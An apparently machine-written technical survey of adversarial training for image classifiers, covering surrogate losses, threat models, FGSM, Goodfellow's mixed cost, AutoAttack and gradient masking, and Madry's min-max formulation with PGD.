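# Loss functions for adversarial training: from Goodfellow's fast gradient cost to Madry's min-max formulation and its successors

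## Adversarial examples, loss functions and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes a machine learning model more robust to small, deliberate changes to its input. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training generates such altered images during training and includes them in the loss function that the training minimizes. Researchers have proposed many versions of this loss function since 2014, and they still disagree about which one to use and how much the choice matters.

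Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. In 2004, spammers were getting past simple filters by adding harmless words to their messages, and in 2012 and 2013 Battista Biggio and others demonstrated attacks that follow a model's gradients. Most research on adversarial training, though, concerns neural networks that classify images.

### Scores, probabilities and losses

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and returns one raw score for each of K classes. These scores are the logits, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the prediction is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

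$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Ideally, training would reduce the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over the data is the error rate. But neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes with each of the model's weights (written θ) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, many thousands of times. A tiny change in the weights almost never flips a prediction, so the 0-1 loss is flat nearly everywhere. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists (Frank, 2025, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*), so it can't be used to work out how to adjust the weights.

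Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in. The usual one is cross-entropy, minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The loss keeps falling as the model grows more confident in the right answer, so its slope is never zero.

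Lowering cross-entropy should lower the number of mistakes, in part because a good surrogate loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, a requirement that Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) set out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Whether cross-entropy meets this requirement depends on the base of the logarithm. A model that misclassifies an example gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least 0.69 with natural logarithms and at least 1 in base 2. The average cross-entropy in base 2 is therefore never below the error rate.

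Consistency is a stronger property. A surrogate loss is consistent if any sequence of models that drives it to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. For two-class problems, Frank cites a 2006 result that a convex (bowl-shaped) loss is consistent exactly when its slope is negative at the point where the model is undecided. The two-class form of cross-entropy meets this condition.

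### Adversarial examples and the threat model

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took an image x, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the closest image x′ to which the network would give that label. Solving this directly is very hard. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the easier problem that they solved instead:

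$$\text{minimise}\quad c\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}(x',l) \quad\text{with}\quad x'\in[0,1]^n$$

The first term keeps the new image close to the old one, and the second favours changes that produce the wrong label. A search over the constant c then finds the smallest change that produces this label. The optimiser was L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates curvature from successive gradients. It was reliable but slow, since every image needed its own series of runs.

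On some datasets a person could not tell the altered images from the originals. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different architecture or training data. Szegedy and colleagues tried training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, which reduced overfitting somewhat. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this went no further at the time because it required a computationally intensive constrained optimisation inside the training loop. Each weight update changes the model, so earlier adversarial examples may no longer fool it and the search has to start again.

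An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Testing a defence requires a definition of "slightly", which the threat model supplies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any mistake (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). The attacker can usually change every pixel at once, each by up to ε in either direction, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. This set of allowed changes is called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.

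Two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, recur in the literature. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the usual limit is ε = 0.3. Although this limit is large, MNIST pixels are close to being either ink or no ink, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, and people can still read digits after changes of about this size. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Its usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale with 256 levels.

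Real attackers have no reason to keep their perturbations within an ℓ∞ ball. Carlini and colleagues call the ℓ∞ ball a highly limited threat model, but defend it because it is precise enough for a claim to be proved wrong, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A model that is robust under it may still fail under those conditions.

### Robust error, and why ordinary training leaves it alone

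The robust error of a model f is the chance that some allowed change causes a mistake:

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\text{there is a }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\text{ and }\arg\max_i f_\theta(x+\delta)_i\ne y\,\Big]$$

Robust accuracy is one minus this number. When ε = 0, the formula gives the ordinary error rate, and one minus that rate is clean accuracy. The attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

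Ordinary training computes the loss only at the training images. A network can therefore have a cross-entropy near zero on every one of them and still give a different answer when an image's pixels change by a few brightness levels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that minimising average loss finds accurate classifiers but often not robust ones. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a large enough network can represent a function that stays constant around each training point, so the networks themselves are probably not the obstacle and robustness has to come from the training procedure.

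Minimising robust error directly is NP-hard for most classes of model, according to *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), meaning that no efficient general method is known. Training therefore uses cross-entropy as a surrogate again, but now minimises the highest value that any allowed change to the input can produce. This still gives an upper bound on robust error. If cross-entropy stays below 0.69 everywhere in the ball, the correct class always has more than half the probability, so no allowed change can cause a mistake.

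However, Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent under attack for every data distribution, a result Frank builds on. In the counterexample, two classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, and a model's score is barely positive everywhere except at the centre, where it is barely negative. As the scores shrink towards zero, the worst-case surrogate loss approaches its minimum. Yet an attacker can force a mistake every time by moving points to the centre or off it, whereas a model that always gave the same answer would be right half the time. The case is contrived, and Frank calls it atypical. For smoothly distributed data, the problem disappears as long as the best robust classifier is, in a technical sense, unique. These theorems cover only two classes.

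### What an attack can and cannot measure

Researchers measure robustness by running an attack, an algorithm that searches the ball around each test image for a point the model misclassifies, and reporting the share of images the model still classifies correctly. They can't check every point in the ball because images have too many dimensions; a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the sign of the loss gradient, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. In papers, robust accuracy has often meant accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps, a usage that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces to Mądry and colleagues.

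A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but an image that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper estimate, and a better attack can only lower it. Random testing doesn't solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

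A proof supplies the missing lower limit for some models, though not for most. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that the most resistant MNIST model it tested kept 93.96% accuracy under attack. The model's designers had a mathematical guarantee of 93.32%, so the true figure lies between the two.

Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients with respect to the input, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's output. One common black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, finds adversarial examples for it, and tries them on the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes such an attack on a network hosted by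 the company MetaMind. The network misclassified 84.24% of the altered inputs, although the attackers could see only the labels it returned. Evaluations of defences normally assume white-box access, because a defender cannot count on keeping the algorithm secret and a model that truly withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones.

White-box attacks need useful gradients, which is a weakness. Gradient masking occurs when a model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack, although harmful changes still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some contained steps with no derivative, some added randomness, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks that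 worked around these obstacles broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was among the nine and did not rely on masking.

A robustness measurement is suspect if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or an attack with no limit on the size of the change ever fails.

Masking can also happen by accident, and cross-entropy makes this easy. Its gradient with respect to the input is

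$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms in the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanish and computer arithmetic rounds them to zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, and PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant. Another model they examined kept 89.48% accuracy under an attack on cross-entropy but 0% under a broader set of attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that models trained on voting data developed the same zero gradients without anyone intending it.

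### AutoAttack

That broader set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed so that it would need no tuning for each new defence. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, resuming from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR) maximises a loss that does not change when someone rescales the logits. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
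- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class, and the attack counts as a success if that change is within ε.
- Square Attack uses random search and up to 5,000 queries to the model. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot mislead it.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Using varied attacks matters because some fail on models that others break. On one CIFAR-10 model with 79.28% clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack alone cut accuracy to 20.44% and the four together cut it to 18.50%. Across 49 models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.

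AutoAttack was still the usual test for CIFAR classifiers in 2026, with a separate version for models that behave randomly, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026). Running it often takes longer than training the model did, according to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). It also gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that gives every real class a "dummy" twin. Training steers adversarial images into the twin, and the final step converts the twin back into the correct class. Standard attacks push an image out of its true class and into the dummy, so the model still classifies it correctly. An attack that pushed against both classes at once cut measured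 robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%. Croce and Hein had themselves recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Carlini and colleagues had already insisted that evaluators design attacks for the specific defence they are testing.

### Three places for a loss

Adversarial training and its evaluation use a loss function in three places. During training, an attack maximises a loss to find the altered input, and the optimiser then minimises a loss to update the weights. Afterwards, a tester maximises a loss to measure the finished model's robustness. These losses can differ. The general algorithm that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distil from the literature in *Adversarial Training* has separate entries for the two training losses, and AutoAttack alone uses more than one loss for testing.

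Xie and colleagues compare several losses that an attacker can maximise. Here $z_{\max}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the largest logit and probability among the wrong classes, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall.

| Loss | Formula | Behaviour in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ | Gradient fades when the model is very confident |
| Margin | $z_{\max}-z_y$ | Positive exactly when the model is wrong, but depends on the scale of the logits |
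| DLR | $(z_{\max}-z_y)/(z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3})$ | Same sign as the margin, and rescaling the logits has no effect |
| Probability margin | $p_{\max}-p_y$ | Same sign as the margin, and takes every logit into account |

Only cross-entropy lacks a fixed value that separates right answers from wrong ones. With ten classes, a model can be right while giving the correct class a probability of 0.2, or wrong while giving it 0.45, and cross-entropy is higher in the first case. This does little harm when the aim is to make the loss small, but it matters more when an attacker tries to make the loss large. For this reason, Robey and colleagues argue that attacker and defender should use different losses. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the first practical version of adversarial training in 2014 and used the same loss in all three places.

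## Goodfellow's cost: averaging clean and perturbed loss

The L-BFGS search was too slow to repeat at every step of training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single gradient step that takes about as long as one ordinary training step. They derived this method from a theory of why adversarial examples exist. Researchers quickly adopted the method but still dispute the theory.

### Many small changes add up

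Earlier explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear. Take a model whose score is $w^\top x$, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. An attacker who adds a perturbation η to the input changes the score by $w^\top\eta$. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, so that $\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score moves by

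$$w^\top\eta=\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|=\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1=\varepsilon m n$$

The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the total shift in the score grows with the number of pixels, n. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, if the weights have an average size m of 0.05 and ε is 0.25, each pixel contributes about 0.0125 and the score moves by 9.8. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by roughly $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or 0.35.

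Designers keep deep networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. The popular ReLU, for example, passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A perturbation chosen to maximize a linear model's loss should therefore raise a deep network's loss too.

### The fast gradient sign method

Let J(θ, x, y) be the cost used to train the network. For a small perturbation,

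$$J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx J(\theta,x,y)+\eta^\top\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)$$

Only the last term depends on η, and it has the same form as $w^\top\eta$, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation is therefore

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Backpropagation, which computes gradients for the weights, also computes the gradient for the input. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because of the chosen threat model. If the threat model instead limits the Euclidean length of η, the same argument gives a step along the gradient itself, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

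On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM made a linear softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, each of whose units outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On ImageNet, FGSM changed GoogLeNet's classification with a perturbation no bigger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

### Disputes over the linear explanation

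Goodfellow and colleagues used linearity to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, they should share its mistakes. To test this, they compared a maxout network with a softmax classifier on altered digits that fooled both. The two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only near stored points and is far from linear, the agreement with the maxout network was 54.3%.

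Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the clean score $w^\top x$ also grows with n, so the attack's effect does not grow relative to it. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. At both sizes, forcing an error on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel. They also built two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. To change the classifier's answer, an attacker has to push the right half past grey towards the other class's colour, and a person would then see the class change too.

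Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the argument in a different way. Layers with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, typically proportional in size to $1/\sqrt{n}$. These weights keep the clean score about the same size while the shift grows as $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, so larger inputs still make the network more vulnerable. In their experiments, this pattern persisted after training. Their result is compatible with the one for enlarged digits. Interpolation adds pixels similar to their neighbours, so the new pixels contribute to the clean score as consistently as they do to the attack, whereas in a new network the weights have random signs and the clean contributions largely cancel.

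Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give the one-step idea some theoretical support. They prove that in a broad class of convolutional networks with random weights, one gradient step changes the predicted class with at least 95% probability. For typical inputs, the step's length relative to the input is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is close to the shortest possible. The theorem covers only untrained networks.

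Linearity also doesn't easily explain why multi-step attacks beat FGSM, since one step is already optimal in a linear model. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise this problem in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and report that researchers still don't agree on an explanation for adversarial examples.

### Logistic regression, where the attack is exact

In logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, FGSM needs no approximation. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and let the score be $w^\top x+b$. The cross-entropy loss is then $\zeta(-y(w^\top x+b))$, where $\zeta(z)=\log(1+e^z)$. This function always increases, so the attacker does the most damage by making $y(w^\top x+b)$ as small as possible. The linear argument shows that the attacker can lower it by exactly $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, using $\eta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. FGSM produces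 the same perturbation, because the gradient of the loss is a positive multiple of $-yw$. The worst-case cost is therefore

$$\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\zeta\big(-y(w^\top(x+\eta)+b)\big)=\zeta\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-y(w^\top x+b)\big)$$

Suppose w = (1, −2, 3), b = 0, x = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), y = 1 and ε = 0.25. The clean score is 0.5 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.5, which gives a loss of 0.20. The absolute values of the weights sum to 6, so the attacker can lower the score by up to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The altered input is (0.25, 0.35, 0.15). Its score is 0, so the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, and the loss rises to 0.69.

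The 2014 paper prints this cost with y outside the bracket, as $\zeta(y(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-w^\top x-b))$. This is correct when y = 1, but the norm term has the wrong sign when y = −1. If the example above had the label −1, its clean loss would be 1.70 and its worst-case loss 3.05, but the printed formula gives 0.69, which would mean the attack lowered the loss. The label should not multiply the norm because the attacker can push the score equally far in either direction, as *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) explains. Feng and Paudice (2026) also give the correct form in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*.

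Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression model that classified 3s and 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised the error rate to 99% at ε = 0.25.

### How the worst-case cost differs from an L1 penalty

The term $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ looks like L1 regularisation, a standard way to keep weights small by adding $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$ to the training cost. Here, however, the term sits inside the loss function. An L1 penalty pushes down on the total size of the weights with a constant force λ. In the adversarial cost the force from each example is

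$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+e^{\,s}},\qquad s=y(w^\top x+b)-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where s is the margin left after the attack. With ε = 0.25, the force is 0.125 when s = 0 but only about 0.0006 when s = 6. The penalty fades once the model classifies an example safely, whereas L1 regularisation keeps shrinking the weights.

The adversarial cost therefore does not limit the overall size of the weights. Doubling w and b doubles s, which lowers the loss on any example that the model still gets right under attack. For data that a linear classifier can separate even after the attack, Feng and Paudice proved that gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches the one with the largest worst-case margin. Ordinary training instead approaches the direction with the largest margin on the clean data. If ε is too large for the data, some examples have a negative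 s, and larger weights increase the loss on them. For this reason, Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial training makes underfitting worse.

In linear regression, too, adversarial training resembles an L1 penalty but is not equivalent to it. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compared adversarial training with Lasso, which adds an L1 penalty to the squared error. On medical data from 442 diabetes patients, the two methods produced nearly identical coefficients as the strength of the penalty or the attack varied. But when a model has more parameters than data points, adversarial training fits the training data exactly for every ε below some threshold, whereas Lasso approaches an exact fit only as its penalty approaches zero.

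L1 regularisation overestimates the attacker more when the model has several classes or layers. It treats every class score as if the attacker could shift it separately, although a single perturbation can rarely align with the weights of all the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training on MNIST with ε = 0.25. When they used an L1 penalty on the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and the network got stuck at an error rate of over 5% on the training data. Smaller coefficients let it train but brought no benefit.

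### The mixed cost

Goodfellow and colleagues recommended adversarial training only for networks with a hidden layer, since a linear model lacks the capacity to resist the attack. Their cost combines the loss on the clean input with the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\tilde J(\theta,x,y)=\alpha J(\theta,x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,J\big(\theta,\;x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big)$$

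Goodfellow et al. set α, the weight on the clean loss, to 0.5. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try other values. At each training step, the algorithm computes the loss on a batch of clean images and its gradient with respect to the pixels. It shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and updates the weights to lower the average of the two losses. It then uses the updated weights to compute the perturbations for the next batch.

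For small ε, this cost has a simple approximation. An FGSM step raises the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient, and averaging halves the increase. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore write the mixed cost as

$$\tilde J\approx J+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\lVert\nabla_x J\rVert_1$$

In a deep network, then, the penalty applies to the loss's sensitivity to each pixel. L1 penalties tend to set many values to zero and leave a few large, which may explain why the first-layer weights in the 2014 paper became more localised and easier to interpret. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) support this account in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They prove that, for two-layer networks trained on a cost closely related to the worst-case cost, the solution favours input gradients with a small L1 norm. The proof applies in the limit as the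 data and network width grow and ε shrinks.

The perturbation can also be applied to the hidden layers. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this, networks with unbounded units learned to make their activations very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. The researchers concluded that it was usually better to perturb the input.

The half-and-half average soon became standard in software. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) report in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that CleverHans, an open-source library Goodfellow helped write, switched to this average whenever a user supplied an attack for training.

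### Why the update ignores the attacker's response

The FGSM perturbation depends on the weights, so a change in the weights affects the adversarial loss in two ways:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta,x+\eta(\theta),y)=\nabla_\theta J+\Big(\frac{d\eta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x J$$

The first term describes how the loss changes if the altered image stays fixed. The second describes how the attacker would alter the image differently once the weights have moved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, call the factor dη/dθ the implicit gradient. With FGSM this factor vanishes because the sign function is flat except where it jumps, so a tiny change in the weights almost never alters the perturbation. Training therefore lowers the loss on the current adversarial image without accounting for how the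 next attack will differ.

In logistic regression, this omission does not change the gradient. If η stays fixed at $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the gradient of $-y\,w^\top\eta$ with respect to w is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the same as the gradient of the true penalty $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. In a deep network, FGSM may miss the worst perturbation, and the two gradients are no longer guaranteed to match.

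Goodfellow and colleagues also tried attacks with useful derivatives, such as adding a multiple of the gradient or rotating the input slightly towards it. Training could then take the attacker's response into account, but the regularising effect was much weaker. They suggested that these examples may have been too easy.

### Results on MNIST

The first experiment used a maxout network already regularised with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The mixed cost lowered the network's error rate on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. The difference is ten images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance.

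A larger network gave clearer evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues raised the number of units per layer from 240 to 1,600. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error rate of 1.14%. With the mixed cost, they used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training, because the clean validation error had levelled off, and then retrained on all 60,000 training images. Four of five runs reached 0.77% and the other reached 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. This was the best published result at the time for models that get no information about which pixels are neighbours, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

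The effect on FGSM examples was much larger. Goodfellow et al. also trained control networks on random noise of the same maximum size, to check whether any perturbation would have the same effect. The table gives the results for ε = 0.25.

| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Mean confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Noise of +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
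| Noise drawn evenly between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Mixed cost | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Adding noise barely helped, as expected from the linear argument. Noise has zero average effect on a linear score, so most noisy images are no harder to classify than the originals, and some are easier. FGSM finds the rare direction in which all the small changes add up. The network trained with the mixed cost was still highly confident when it was wrong, which is a serious weakness.

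Adversarial examples also transferred between the networks. Those made for the adversarially trained network fooled the original one 40.9% of the time, and those made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. The second rate is slightly higher than the 17.9% that FGSM achieved using the adversarially trained network's own gradients. By later standards, a transfer attack that outperforms a direct one is a warning sign of gradient masking, though the gap here is small and the paper does not discuss it.

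These experiments show that the mixed cost is a regulariser that takes little computation and makes a network much more resistant to FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues described the procedure as minimising the worst-case error under attack, but they reported only attacks that take a single gradient step. Later work showed that networks trained on FGSM examples alone can fail almost completely under PGD, which takes many steps.

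## Madry's cost: minimising the worst loss near each example

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to protect against the worst case, but their mixed cost measures the loss at only two points per image: the clean image and the end of one gradient step. Mądry and colleagues made the worst case itself the training cost:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

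Here L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, and $\mathcal D$ is the distribution that the images and labels come from. $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, which in Mądry and colleagues' experiments is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The inner maximisation looks for the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss on an image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst losses, ρ(θ), which they call the adversarial loss.

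Suppose a network's loss on a clean image is 0.1, an FGSM step raises it to 0.9, and the worst point in the ball has a loss of 1.6. For this image, the ordinary training cost is 0.1, the mixed cost is 0.5 and the min-max cost is 1.6. The min-max cost has no separate term for the clean image, but the clean image is in the ball, so its loss cannot exceed the worst loss.

### Forerunners

Mądry and colleagues trace min-max formulas back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed in the 1930s and 1940s to choose the decision rule whose largest possible expected loss is smallest. Robust optimisation later applied the same principle to planning with uncertain data. A planner who has only approximate figures for costs and constraints specifies an "uncertainty set" of values they might take, then picks the plan that does best under the worst values in the set. The set has to be limited because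 no plan can withstand arbitrary errors. In adversarial training, the uncertainty set is the ball around each image.

Two papers brought this idea to neural networks in November 2015. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) wrote the training cost as a sum of worst losses and noted that Goodfellow's formula for logistic regression is a special case. They also proved that the problem is convex for logistic regression, so gradient descent can find the best weights. For deep networks, which lack this guarantee, they approximated the network by a linear function, took a single step to the worst point of that approximation, and trained only on the altered images. Under one-step attacks with a Euclidean length of 1.5 on MNIST, a convolutional network trained this way kept 96.3% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for Goodfellow's method and 51.9% for ordinary training.

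In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) started from robust optimisation and arrived at the same min-max objective. They considered exact maximisation intractable in general, so their algorithm alternates one step that changes the pixels to raise the loss with one step that changes the weights to lower it. This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. When the perturbation is limited to an ℓ∞ ball, the pixel step is FGSM, and they concluded that Goodfellow's method is a form of robust optimisation. They mentioned projected gradient descent only as a way to solve the linearised problem for other uncertainty sets.

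Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 adversarial MNIST images that fooled an ordinary network. After retraining with their method, the network classified 80% of them correctly, and its clean accuracy rose from 99.09% to 99.33%. However, those images were made to fool the old weights, and the only new attack they tried on the retrained network was FGSM. Mądry and colleagues objected that tests using only FGSM are unreliable, pointing to a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. FGSM misses this attack because it moves every pixel by the full ε, which never produces the grey image.

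### From one gradient step to many

The min-max cost does not specify how to find the maximum. FGSM approximates it in one step by maximising a linear approximation of the loss. Training only on FGSM images, without the clean-image half of Goodfellow's cost, therefore minimises a linearised version of the min-max cost.

In a deep network the gradient can change within the ball. If the loss rises over the first three brightness levels and then falls, a single step of eight overshoots the peak. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

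$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t}L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π returns the nearest point in the allowed set. Each step maximises a linear approximation of the loss within a small box that extends α in each direction, so PGD repeats FGSM at a scale where the approximation is more accurate. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. The formula in the 2017 preprint evaluates the gradient at the original image x, which would send every step in the same direction, but the version that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 correctly evaluates it at $x^t$.

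Mądry and colleagues credit the multi-step attack they use to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who had reported in 2016 that training with iterative attacks took too much computation and brought no significant benefit. Mądry and colleagues found that it did bring a significant benefit on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### The training loop

For each batch of images, training with PGD works as follows:

1. Draw a random offset between −ε and +ε for every pixel and add it to the image.
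2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the altered image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Bring back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value or outside the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken k steps.
6. Compute the loss on the final images with their original labels, and update the weights to lower it while holding the perturbations fixed.

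For the last step, Mądry and colleagues rely on a theorem by Danskin whose conditions neural networks do not fully meet.

On CIFAR-10, Madry et al. used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, in units of 1/255. A pixel with an original brightness of 100 and a random offset of +3 starts the attack at 103. If the loss rises with brightness, the first two steps take the pixel to 105 and 107. The third takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108, the maximum allowed. It stays there as long as the gradient keeps its sign. If changes in other pixels flip the sign, the next step lowers it to 106.

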